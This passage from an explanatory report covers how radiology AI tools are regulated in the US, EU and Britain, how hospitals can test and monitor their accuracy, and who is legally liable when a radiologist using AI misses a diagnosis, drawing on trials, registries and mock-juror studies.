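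Another concern was who would check the tools. American radiology practices get no dedicated payment for testing or monitoring AI, and small ones mostly have to rely on the maker's claims. The exemption would also have ended the public summaries that the FDA releases with each 510(k), which are the main source of information about a tool for anyone who hasn't bought it. The college wanted makers to publish an equivalent and to sell exempted tools only to sites that report results to an independent national registry.

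The college came close to Harrison.ai's position on one point. It suggested that if only qualified readers may use a tool, the FDA could consider relying on the software's accuracy alone instead of asking for evidence that it improves their reading. The experiments on automation bias count against this. In the study by Taib and colleagues, experienced readers missed cancers with the software that they had found without it, and a test of the software alone would not have detected that decline.

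RSNA opposed the exemption outright. It argued that success with mammograms shows little about performance on lung nodules, because the patients, images and types of failure all differ. Failures in radiology AI also tend to go unnoticed, since a missed finding doesn't look like a malfunction. RSNA wrote that doctors would have to accept new tools on "trust in the developer rather than trust in the evidence".

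### The refusal

The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. Most of the more than 45 public comments had opposed it, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, which summarises the agency's 16-page reply.

The FDA's first reason was that one clearance does not show that a company can make the next tool competently. It had looked at all the 510(k)s it cleared under one product code over several years and found that its reviewers had put each one on hold, partly because of problems with the performance testing or its results. Many of the makers already had a clearance for a similar tool. Two-thirds of the companies on the FDA's AI list have a record of only one authorised device.

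Harrison.ai draws the opposite conclusion from the same figure, arguing that if every maker has trouble, the FDA's expectations should be re-examined. The figure doesn't show whether that is right, because all of these tools eventually passed review. The holds may have caught real weaknesses, or they may only have delayed the tools by some months. It would help to know how many makers had to change their software, drop a finding or lower a claim about accuracy, and the FDA could presumably count them from its files.

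The agency also objected to treating detection and diagnosis as interchangeable. A detection tool has to find the spot, while a diagnostic tool scores a spot the radiologist has already picked out, so experience in testing one may not help much in testing the other.

Harrison.ai argued that radiologists would readily notice changes that made a tool less safe. The FDA's strongest objection was that nobody may know whether a patient really has the disease until a wrong output has already led to a wrong diagnosis, a problem that remains however careful the company is. On a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor often can't tell a correct flag from a false one without a biopsy. Evidence from hospital use also supports the FDA. When American radiologists began to reject far fewer of a clot detector's flags, researchers could not tell whether the radiologists had learned to trust a good tool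 or had stopped checking it.

Harrison.ai had also proposed that makers assess the risk of their own devices and decide whether their monitoring plans were adequate, which would have left the FDA no way to evaluate each plan. The agency also thought it had no legal power to grant the exemption (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*).

The FDA suggested change control plans as another way to get some of what the company wanted. Harrison.ai replied that these plans don't solve the main problem because a tool that detects many findings would still need the same evidence, which is a fair point. The company now wants the FDA to accept more data from other countries. This seems its most reasonable request, provided the patients and scanners resemble American ones.

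### Breakthrough status for report-drafting tools

In 2026 three companies received breakthrough designation for software that drafts radiology reports. Cognita, a unit of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, received it in March for chest X-rays, Aidoc (2026) in June for First Read, and Harrison.ai in November. The designation is not an endorsement, despite its name.

A company requests breakthrough designation before it applies to sell a device. The device must offer more effective treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition, and the FDA aims to decide within 60 days. If the FDA grants the designation, the company gets more frequent meetings with the agency, the chance to agree a trial plan in advance, and priority review. It must still meet the usual standards before it can sell the device, according to the FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program*.

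By the end of June 2026 the FDA had granted 1,320 breakthrough designations, and 210 of those devices (16%) had been authorised. Many of the others are still in development. Stanford Law School found that about one in ten authorised breakthrough devices had been recalled.

The designation may also cover only a small part of what the product does. Palmer reported that Aidoc's applies when First Read detects and describes four life-threatening findings, but a draft report can mention thousands. Harrison.ai announced its designation together with a pilot study in which drafts cut reporting time by 49% (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*). That figure is the company's own, and the FDA's decision does not confirm it.

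Drafts are hard to test because small error rates add up. Sham Sokka of DeepHealth told Palmer that these tools must be highly specific as well as sensitive. If a program checks for 100 findings and wrongly reports each one in 1% of the people who don't have it, about 63% of healthy people get a draft with at least one false finding, assuming the errors are independent. At an error rate of 0.1%, nearly 10% still do.

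The FDA has not yet settled how to evaluate devices that use generative AI. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how it should assess their risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The agency received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a society of regulatory specialists.

Carey explains in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that, under guidance from January 2026, a program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a report summary with a recommended diagnosis need not count as a medical device. Because a program that analyses the image itself always counts as one, two products could produce almost the same paragraph and only one would need the FDA's permission.

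### CE marking in Europe

In the European Union, a maker applies to a notified body rather than to a regulator like the FDA. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national government has authorised to inspect devices. If it is satisfied, the maker can put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU.

How closely the notified body examines a device depends on its class, which runs from I through IIa and IIb to III. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is in IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage someone's health or lead to surgery, and in III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. In practice, most radiology software is in IIa or IIb, although a literal reading of the rule might put much of it in III because a missed cancer can kill.

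The maker must provide a clinical evaluation, a review of the evidence that the device performs as claimed and that its benefits outweigh its risks. For class IIa and IIb software, this evidence can come from published research and tests on stored images, without a new trial. Outsiders usually can't read the evaluation. The EU requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. The FDA publishes a summary with every 510(k), though it is often short.

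The EU's AI Act adds requirements for AI in devices that must be assessed by a notified body. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Hospitals must assign this oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI. The new date for AI in products such as medical devices is August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A tool already on sale by then will generally have to comply only if its maker significantly changes the design.

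The Act's duties don't clearly forbid autonomous reading. It requires oversight in proportion to a system's risk and autonomy, but doesn't require a person to look at every result. It might be enough for a radiologist to monitor the tool's overall figures and be able to switch it off, though this would not catch a tumour the tool missed in an individual patient.

### Software certified to report alone

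Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, obtained a class IIb CE mark in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays on its own when it classifies them as normal with high confidence. Radiologists report the rest.

In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Danish researchers led by Louis Plesner tested the program on stored X-rays from 1,529 patients. It correctly held back 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays for a radiologist, while radiologists had identified only 72.3% of them as abnormal in their original reports. But it cleared only 28% of the normal X-rays. Most of these hospital patients had abnormal X-rays, so the program could have reported only about 8% of all the X-rays without a radiologist. It would save far more work in a clinic that screens healthy people.

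Vara received certification in September 2026 that allows its software to report clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them. The certification applies in 32 European countries, according to Blake.

In the PRAIM study, radiologists found 20 cancers despite a normal tag from the software. Based on the study's detection rate, the AI group had about 262,000 women, of whom about 156,000 had a normal tag. A woman with a normal tag therefore had about a one in 7,800 chance of having a cancer that a radiologist would have caught and the software alone would not. This figure leaves out cancers that both missed.

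Whether that is acceptable depends on what the radiologists do with the time they save. If they spend it reading the remaining mammograms more carefully, they might find 20 more cancers. If the programme just employs fewer radiologists, the 20 women lose a diagnosis they would have had. Vara has promised to monitor its software's results at each site, but monitoring can't give those women an earlier diagnosis.

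The CE mark lets Vara sell this function, but most European screening programmes still require double reading, so their rules would have to change before they could use it.

The United States has also allowed a program to diagnose without a specialist, though from photographs of the eye. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, for people with diabetes, through De Novo, its route for new kinds of device that have no suitable existing device to compare them with. The maker had to run a trial on 900 patients in ordinary primary care clinics and beat preset targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The program achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. This is stronger evidence than a test on stored images, because the clinics' own staff took the pictures.

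### Britain

Great Britain has its own regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, but still accepts CE-marked devices under transitional arrangements. Its own rules are based on older EU rules and let the makers of some diagnostic software certify it themselves. The agency intends to move much of that software into higher risk classes.

In Britain, permission to sell a tool matters less than whether the National Health Service (NHS) will use it. Regulations on medical radiation require a recorded clinical evaluation of every X-ray, and British authorities have generally taken this to mean an evaluation by a qualified person. A certified autonomous tool could therefore be legal to sell but unusable without a human reader. The NHS is testing AI for breast screening in a trial planned to include nearly 700,000 women before deciding whether to adopt it.

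The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to use, has come closest to an official policy on early use. In January 2025 it allowed urgent care departments to use four programs that look for fractures, including Gleamer's BoneView, while they collect the missing evidence. A health professional also reads every image. In 2023 NICE had concluded that hospitals should do more research before using software that looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays. It sensibly treated tools with incomplete evidence differently according to how much harm a mistake was likely to do.

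### Is parity ever the test?

None of these regimes makes expert parity a general condition of sale.

| Route | What the maker compares the tool with | Can it pass if it reads worse than an average radiologist? |
|---|---|---|
| US triage tool | An earlier device, plus a test of how well it sorts scans | Yes |
| US marking or diagnostic tool | An earlier device, plus radiologists reading without the tool | Yes, if they read better with it |
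| IDx-DR in the US | Fixed targets for sensitivity and specificity | Yes, where specialists exceed the targets |
| EU device | The maker's own claims, and a balance of benefit and risk | Yes, if the benefits still outweigh the risks |

The EU's rules come closest to requiring parity with radiologists. A notified body must weigh a tool's benefits and risks in light of the "state of the art" in medicine. For a tool that reports without a radiologist, that is presumably a radiologist's reading, or two radiologists' readings in breast screening, so the notified body could reasonably insist on a direct comparison. But the regulation doesn't specify the margin, the reference standard or the length of follow-up, so two notified bodies could ask for different evidence.

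That vagueness does little harm for tools that mark findings, which shouldn't be judged on whether they match radiologists. It matters much more for autonomous tools. A European hospital that is offered one can't assume the certificate shows how it compares with the radiologists it would replace, so the hospital has to ask the maker for that comparison, including cancers found later in patients whose images the software had cleared.

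## How can a hospital test and monitor a tool whose accuracy is not settled?

A hospital that buys an AI reading tool rarely knows how well it will read the hospital's own images, because the maker tested it on other hospitals' patients and machines. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a framework for radiology departments, recommends testing the tool on the hospital's own data, then running a limited trial, then moving to full use with continued checks. The hospital can learn something about the tool's accuracy from the first test, before the tool affects any patient, and more from the limited trial.

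### Old images first

The cheapest test is to run the tool on archived images whose diagnoses the hospital already knows. This carries no risk to patients and would have exposed the Swiss program's trouble with Philips mammograms. It also shows which images the tool can't process. In St. Gallen, Blum and colleagues had to leave out 4,256 examinations from a site whose machine was incompatible with the program, and the program failed on another 485, partly because some images were incomplete.

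Collecting enough patients with the disease is harder. Seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester did this for lung cancer by linking the regional cancer registry to their image archives (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*). They found 1,282 people who had a chest X-ray within six months of a lung cancer diagnosis. Software from Annalise.ai flagged 95.9% of them at the setting the trusts chose. Some Annalise.ai staff worked on the study.

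That figure covers only cancers that radiologists had noticed, because the team left out X-rays whose original report mentioned nothing that needed follow-up. This makes sense for software that only reorders a queue, but the test can't show whether the tool finds what radiologists overlook. Up to 20% of lung cancers don't show on a chest X-ray. If the tool caught none of those, its sensitivity for all lung cancers would be about 77%.

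Old images also go out of date. The oldest images have the most reliable diagnoses, because only those patients have had years of follow-up, but the hospital may have replaced its machines since then. British services had this problem when they tested Google's mammography tool in 2023 with a threshold based on mammograms from around 2016.

### How many patients it takes

The number of patients a hospital needs depends on how precise an answer it wants:

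*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the expected sensitivity, *d* is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value that gives 95% confidence. For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of five points, *n* is 246 patients with the disease. If screening finds seven cancers per 1,000 women, a hospital has to screen about 35,000 women to find 246 cancers.

A hospital can measure the tool's sensitivity to within ten points with only 62 cancers, which means screening about 8,900 women. But a range of 70% to 90% can't show whether the tool is better or worse than radiologists, whose sensitivity in the Swedish trial was 73.8% without AI and 80.5% with it.

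False alarms are much easier to measure because nearly everyone screened is healthy. The table shows how long a service that screens 10,000 women a year would need to answer different questions.

| What the service measures | What it can detect | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mammograms the tool flags | A fall from 23% to 5%, as on the Philips machines | About a week |
| Specificity | Its value to within one point, if it is about 97% | About six weeks |
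| Number of cancers found | A fall of a quarter or more, since chance alone can move the expected 70 a year to anywhere from 54 to 86 | About a year |
| Sensitivity | Its value to within five points | Three and a half years, plus follow-up |

Other diseases pose the same problem. Bramley and colleagues assumed that 1% of chest X-rays requested by family doctors show a lung cancer, so finding 246 cancers would take 24,600 X-rays. The seven trusts together did 13,802 in two months, so an average trust would need about two years to do that many.

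The total number of images in a test can therefore be misleading. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried out a monitoring platform at two NHS trusts and used a version of the same formula to set a minimum of 383 chest X-rays for each patient group. That is enough to estimate how often a tool flags something, but 383 X-rays requested by family doctors would include only about four lung cancers, far too few to estimate sensitivity.

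Most hospitals can therefore either watch quick, indirect signals such as recall rates or pool their cases. Pooling doesn't require them to share images. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system that runs the same packaged program on several hospitals' archives without moving the data. Most of the models on that platform had not got beyond integration or tests on past images, and only two had completed a run on current patients.

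### Running it silently

In a silent trial, the tool reads current patients' images as they arrive, but clinicians don't see its output. *STEP* (2026), a paper on such trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 silent trials across medicine in 16 countries. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review of the same type, led by researchers in Adelaide, found that methods varied enormously and clear guidelines were lacking.

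A silent trial quickly exposes technical faults and excess false alarms. At the 12 London sites where Kelly and colleagues ran Google's tool, it typically finished reading a mammogram 18 minutes after the screening, while the first radiologist read it after two days. The trial also uncovered obstacles that an accuracy test would miss. The screening programme's computer system couldn't record AI results automatically and required a reason for each recall, which the tool didn't provide. Eight of the nine services the researchers interviewed still used paper to tell staff which reading came next.

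The trial showed much less about how often the tool misses cancers. Radiologists found 73 cancers among the 9,266 women. If the tool's true sensitivity were 80%, an estimate based on 73 cancers would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. At one of the two services, which had only 23 cancers, the margin would be 16 points. These figures also leave out any cancers that the radiologists missed, because the trial was too short for them to appear.

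Running the tool silently also raises an ethical problem, because the tool may correctly flag a cancer that the radiologists missed, and the patient doesn't benefit if nobody looks at the output. A hospital could have a radiologist review the disagreements every week, which would also reveal some of the cancers that radiologists miss. But at Google's first threshold, the tool flagged at least seven more women in every 100 than the first reader did, so this review would have been a lot of work.

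A silent trial also can't show how radiologists will respond to the tool, because they never see its output.

### Setting the operating point

The hospital can use the results of the silent run to choose an operating point that suits its patients and staff. In Greater Manchester, this meant choosing which of the software's 124 findings should move an X-ray up the reporting queue. Bramley and colleagues compared three lists of findings.

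| Findings that trigger priority | Sensitivity | Specificity | X-rays moved up the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 90.0% | 10.8% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 79.1% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% |

The trusts chose the middle list, which has 32 findings. The researchers estimated that, across the 13,802 X-rays, going from 18 findings to 32 would prioritise seven more cancers and 1,490 more X-rays without cancer, or about 210 for each extra cancer. Going from 32 to 41 would add two cancers and 2,245 X-rays without cancer, or over 1,100 for each extra cancer. Marking more than a third of the X-rays as urgent also does little to get the truly urgent ones read sooner.

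Kelly and colleagues instead wanted the tool's recall rate to be at most two percentage points above the first reader's. They also wanted it to send fewer than 2.5 times as many cases to arbitration, where further readers settle disagreements. After the reset, the tool just met the recall limit at one service, but at the other its recall rate was still about five points above the reader's. A single adjustment based on two weeks of data may not be enough, because the mix of women varied considerably from week to week.

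A hospital that raises the threshold until recalls look normal should rerun the tool at the new setting on its archive of known cancers, because recall rates don't show how many more cancers a stricter threshold will miss. The final check should use images that weren't used to choose the threshold, since any setting looks better on the images it was fitted to.

The operating point also determines much of the benefit. Ciurescu and colleagues point out that the threshold for sorting mammograms determines how much reading work is saved. A hospital that chooses a more cautious threshold than a published trial used can't expect the same saving.

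### Letting some radiologists use it

The *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* allows a practice to do its acceptance testing with a few qualified users before everyone gets the tool. It says the practice should agree beforehand on what performance is acceptable. The American College of Radiology wrote the guidance with a society for imaging informatics. The college's council approved it at its 2026 annual meeting (American College of Radiology, 2026), and by the college's usual rule it took effect on 1 October.

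A trial in which radiologists use the tool is the first step that can show whether they read faster with it or override it sensibly. The hospital should have a computer choose at random which scans they read with AI. If the radiologists choose, the comparison will have the same bias as the German PRAIM study.

Luis and colleagues tested one way of tracking how readers respond to AI over time. At each of two trusts, four readers used AI on old chest X-rays in ten sessions over three months and accepted or rejected its output. At one trust, agreement with the AI stayed at about 72%. At the other, the researchers' model estimated that it rose from roughly 71% in the first session to 83% in the last. The readers at the second trust were less senior and fitted the sessions around their clinical duties, which may explain the difference.

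The study had no reference standard, so it couldn't show whether these readers had learned when to trust the tool or had stopped checking it. A department could find out by mixing in old cases with known diagnoses, including some the tool got wrong, and seeing whether readers still catch the errors.

A short trial can miss slow changes in how radiologists supervise a tool. In the American hospitals with lung-clot software, radiologists rejected far fewer of its flags in the second year than in the first, which a three-month trial would have missed. The first users are also likely to be the most interested, and may check the tool more carefully than their colleagues will.

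### Widening the role

Vara expanded the role of its mammography software in stages. The software began by assisting radiologists, then gained a CE mark as an independent second reader in 2025 and another in 2026 for reporting normal mammograms without a radiologist. Vara says PRAIM made the second-reader approval possible. But in PRAIM two radiologists still read every mammogram, and The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* warns screening programmes that this differs from the use now certified.

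Each new role therefore needs its own test. Before a hospital lets software clear mammograms alone, it can have radiologists keep reading all of them while it records which ones the software would have cleared. It can then count the cancers the radiologists found in that group.

Once radiologists stop reading the mammograms that software clears, checking those mammograms for missed cancers becomes very hard. Suppose software clears 6,000 mammograms a year and a radiologist reads a random 600 of them. PRAIM's results suggest that about one in 7,800 would contain a cancer the radiologist could catch, so the chance of finding even one in the sample is about one in 13. Finding none would be weak reassurance, because the true rate could still be as high as five per 1,000, not far below the seven per 1,000 among unsorted mammograms. To detect even a gross failure, such as software that clears mammograms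 without regard to their content, a hospital would have to sample for several years or combine its samples with those of many other hospitals.

The remaining evidence comes from cancers that appear later. Among the women in the older British mammograms, more than half of the cancers were found only after the first screening, most of them at the next round about three years later. Local databases were also missing some interval cancers, so Kelly and colleagues had to add cases to match the national figures. In an emergency department, a missed clot may cause symptoms within days, but if the patient goes to a different hospital, staff at the original one may never find out.

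By the time a missed cancer is discovered, the hospital may be using a newer version of the tool. The hospital can learn from the case only if it recorded the version, threshold and output. Luis and colleagues lost part of the data from one of their trusts because their platform deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days.

### How Vara watches its software

The public information about ATMON, Vara's monitoring system, comes from the company. According to Vara, the system monitors each screening site's operating point and tracks changes in mammography hardware, system health, cancer detection and recall rates. If any of these goes outside set limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading everything. The company says it has tracked every case in clinical use since 2019. Its announcement doesn't include the limits or how often a site has crossed them.

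The system should be good at catching failures that show up quickly. If a new machine halved the share of mammograms the software flags, staff would be able to see the change within days. A blind spot for one kind of tumour would take longer to notice. In PRAIM, the software tagged 20 of 1,679 cancers as normal, about 1.2%. If that share rose tenfold, a site that normally finds 70 cancers a year would find about eight fewer, a drop well within the range of chance.

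Vara can do better by combining data from its sites. It says it handles more than 250,000 screenings a month in Germany, although The Next Web found 150,000 on the company's newsletter page. Even at the lower figure, the sites would normally find about 1,050 cancers a month, and a 12% drop would be distinguishable from chance within a month or two. But if only one make of machine caused the problem, the combined total would dilute it, so the company would have to check each make separately.

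Returning a site to human reading also requires enough radiologists. A programme that has used the software to cut its staff could face a backlog when the alarm goes off, so it should decide in advance who would take over the work.

### Registries

The American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI, which compares a tool's results at one site with those at similar sites and with national figures. According to the college's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a language model reads each radiologist's report and records whether it mentions the finding the tool looks for, such as a brain bleed. The registry then counts how often the tool's result matched the extracted answer. The college calls that answer "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it.

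Using language models to check a tool against radiology reports is cheap enough to cover every scan, but the models can extract findings incorrectly. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) tested nine language models on the reports of 29,766 head CTs to check a triage tool. The best AUC was 0.78, although newer models may do better.

A more serious problem is that the radiologist may have seen the tool's output before writing the report. Suppose that 100 patients have a disease, the tool flags 70 of them, and radiologists accept all the correct flags. If they read the rest carefully and find 24 of the other 30, the reports mention 94 cases and the tool appears to have a sensitivity of 74% (70 of 94). If they come to rely on the tool and find only 15 of the 30, the reports mention 85 cases and the tool's sensitivity in the registry appears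 to rise to 82% (70 of 85), even though nine more patients go undiagnosed.

A registry is therefore best at spotting a site that differs from the others, for example after a change of scanner. The college's listed uses include detecting brain bleeds, lung clots and spinal fractures, but not cancer, which takes the longest to confirm.

Britain has a registry with a narrower purpose, where the Royal College of Radiologists invites departments to record which AI tools they use. It held no performance data when Chow, Lee and Wu described it in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025), but it can help a hospital find others with the same product. Since October 2024, regulations have also required healthcare providers to keep a list, with current versions, of software that helps interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation. In *Post-deployment monitoring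 and safety reporting* (2026), the Royal College advises departments to make one person responsible for monitoring and to check outputs against pathology results where they can.

### Who pays for the checking

Joining the American registry costs between $1,500 and $12,500, depending on a practice's size, plus a one-off fee of $500. Even a small practice could probably afford that. Staff time is the larger expense, and American practices receive no dedicated payment for it. Re-reading the 4,842 scans that Aidoc's clot detector had cleared at the London trust would have taken a specialist about 400 hours, at five minutes per scan.

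Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States in 2024 and found that most monitoring meant comparing the AI's results with old reports by hand. The radiologists' main complaint was a lack of time and resources, and the researchers suggest regional networks to support small hospitals. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI tools of all kinds after introducing them in 2024, but most of those hospitals did not continuously check for drift, a change in accuracy after release.

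Central funding doesn't remove the difficulty of introducing these tools. In a £21 million NHS programme for chest imaging, contracting took four to ten months longer than planned (Digital Health, *It's harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study*, 2025). Eighteen months after contracting should have finished, 23 of 66 trusts were still not using the tools (Tanner, *A third of hospital trusts not yet using AI tools*, 2025).

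Makers could reasonably pay for some of the checking, since they learn from the results. But they would then have an interest in the findings, so the hospital should keep its own copy of the data and decide for itself when to switch the tool off. The American practice parameter likewise excludes a tool's maker from a practice's discussions about whether to use it.

### Telling patients

A silent trial doesn't change anyone's care, so the main question for consent is whether the hospital may use patients' images. The London trial included women unless they opted out, and 43 opted out, about one for every 250 cases. The Greater Manchester trusts treated their silent run as a service evaluation, which didn't need formal ethical approval, and anonymised the data.

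Patients have more at stake once an AI tool's output can affect their diagnosis. The American practice parameter encourages openness with patients about AI even where the law doesn't require it. A hospital whose radiologists still read every image could reasonably disclose its use of AI in a general notice. If software may clear a woman's mammogram alone, she should know before the screening that a radiologist might not look at it, and be able to ask for one. In the Swedish trial, where at least one radiologist read every mammogram, 172 of 106,106 women declined to take part. More might ask for a radiologist if the software were reading alone, but even ten times as many would be fewer than 2% of the women screened.

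## Who answers for a missed diagnosis when a radiologist read with AI?

When a radiologist working with AI misses a diagnosis, the radiologist who signed the report or the hospital that employs them is usually legally responsible. The patient normally sues for negligence, meaning harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Courts have decided almost no cases about AI reading, so lawyers predict the outcome from general negligence law and from experiments in which members of the public act as jurors.

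### What the patient has to prove

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues wrote an example for one of those experiments. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The clot-dissolving drug t-PA may limit the damage if a clot is blocking an artery in the brain, but it can make a brain bleed far worse, so doctors order a head CT. AI software correctly flags a bleed, but the radiologist disagrees and reports none. The doctors give the drug, and the patient suffers irreversible brain damage.

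The patient has to prove that the radiologist owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them harm. The duty and the harm are obvious here, so the two sides will argue about whether the radiologist breached the duty and whether that caused the harm.

A breach means falling below the standard of care, the care a reasonably careful practitioner would have given. Missing the bleed doesn't prove a breach, because careful radiologists sometimes disagree about a head CT and a faint bleed is much easier to see in hindsight. Expert witnesses therefore argue about whether a careful colleague would have reported it.

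In the United States, a jury usually hears experts hired by each side. In Germany, the court routinely appoints its own expert, whose opinion is often decisive, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026). In England, a judge decides, and a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of colleagues would have done the same and their view has a logical basis. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the English health service, says the two judgments behind that rule, Bolam and Bolitho, still govern claims involving AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, also concluded that Bolam applies, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026).

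Causation can defeat a claim even when the breach is clear, because the patient usually has to show that careful work would more likely than not have prevented the injury. Suppose that 100 patients with this kind of bleed get the drug and 90 suffer severe brain damage, but 40 would have suffered it anyway from the bleeding itself. A correct report would have spared 50 of the 90, or 56%, so the claim can succeed. If the bleeding alone would have injured 50, a correct report would have spared only 40 of the 90, or 44%, and the claim would fail even though the radiologist made the same mistake. (Some American states let patients claim for a lost chance of a better outcome.)

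### Right or wrong, followed or overridden

The usual starting point for AI cases is a scheme by Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. In their example, software recommends a chemotherapy dose, and eight scenarios vary whether the dose is standard, whether it is right, and whether the doctor follows the recommendation. The doctor risks liability only by departing from standard care and injuring the patient. According to Ridley, in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, they concluded that AI is legally safest as a "confirmatory tool".

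That advice is harder to apply to image reading than to prescribing, because a drug has a standard dose but there is no standard answer to whether a particular scan shows a bleed. The standard of care concerns how carefully the radiologist looks, and a careful radiologist would consider a flag from the software.

| | Radiologist follows the software | Radiologist overrides the software |
|---|---|---|
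| Software is right | Correct report, so no claim over the reading | Bleed goes unreported; the radiologist is most exposed here |
| Software is wrong | Missed bleed, or a false one; the radiologist is still responsible | Correct report, so no claim, though a second look may delay treatment |

A missed diagnosis is hardest to defend when the radiologist overrode a correct AI flag. Without the software, a court would ask whether a careful radiologist would have noticed a bleed unprompted. With a flag on the screen, it would probably ask whether a careful radiologist would have dismissed the marked spot after looking at it. A radiologist who examined the spot, compared it with an older scan and judged it a harmless calcium deposit may have met the standard. One who never opened the alert probably did not, and the hospital's computers may have a record of that. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues,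 for example, could tell how often each radiologist had moved the cursor over a clot detector's alerts.

A radiologist who accepts a wrong all-clear from AI has little legal protection. NHS Resolution tells clinicians to check AI results before making a decision, as they would with any other test. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, holds them responsible for decisions they make when using AI, according to the magazine HSJ (2026). If careful radiologists would have seen a bleed, the software's failure to flag it is no excuse. The defence could still argue that the failure shows the bleed was faint, but that is weak evidence because software and people often miss different things.

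The software might also flag a bleed that isn't there. If the radiologist agrees, a patient with a blocked artery goes without the drug. A careful reading might have found no bleed, so there may be a breach. However, the drug improves the outcome for only a minority of those who get it, so the patient may be unable to prove that it would probably have helped.

Price and colleagues predicted that doctors would be able to cite AI advice as a defense well before courts held them liable for rejecting it, according to HealthExec. Their prediction concerned advice to depart from standard care. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that in image reading, doctors may be held liable for rejecting correct AI advice before they can use such advice as a defense.

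### Few cases to go on

There are too few court rulings to test these predictions. In 2019, Price and colleagues found essentially no case law, and NHS Resolution still knew of none that clarified the standard of care with AI when it wrote its guidance. In November 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported that, according to experts, there were few precedents in fields like radiology.

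*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 report that NHS Resolution had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. HSJ reports that the General Medical Council received eight complaints about doctors' use of AI across all of medicine in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. The council investigated two of the eight and closed the others at the first stage. In an Alabama wrongful-death case involving software that screens for heart abnormalities, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026).

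Most malpractice cases settle out of court, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, and most mistakes never lead to a claim, so the lack of rulings doesn't mean that mistakes are rare. Ben Strong of vRad, an American company whose radiologists read scans remotely, estimates in Carey's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* that the average radiologist faces at least one claim per 100,000 studies, or about one every seven years. At the everyday error rate of about 4%, those studies would contain about 4,000 errors. AI could lead to more claims, because a stored flag makes an old mistake easier to find and to show to a jury.

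### What mock jurors decided

In 2025 Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment in which 1,334 people judged lawsuits over a missed brain bleed or a lung cancer missed on a CT scan. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, the radiologist had no AI. In the others, the AI either flagged the abnormality or missed it too, and some people also learned how often the AI was wrong.

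The team's second experiment, published in March 2026, used only the brain bleed and 282 new people. In both versions, the AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist reported none. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the flag and again afterwards.

| What people read about the brain bleed | Share siding with the patient |
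|---|---|
| 2025: no AI | 56.3% |
| 2025: AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| 2025: same, and they learned how often the AI's all-clears are wrong | About a third |
| 2025: AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| 2026: AI flagged the bleed, radiologist read once | About 75% (106 of 142) |
| 2026: AI flagged the bleed, radiologist read before and after | 53% (74 of 140) |

When the radiologist rejected a correct AI flag, the share of people siding with the plaintiff rose by about 17 points compared with having no AI. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the plaintiff when the AI had flagged the tumour. An AI that also missed the bleed seemed to help the radiologist slightly, but at most about 270 people read each version of the case, so chance could easily explain the six-point gap.

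People were less likely to blame the radiologist when they learned how often the AI made errors. When the AI had also missed the bleed, learning how often its all-clears were wrong cut support for the patient from half to a third. Bettelheim reports that learning the AI's error rate also reduced blame when the AI had flagged the abnormality. Bernstein suspects that many people assume AI is always right until someone tells them otherwise.

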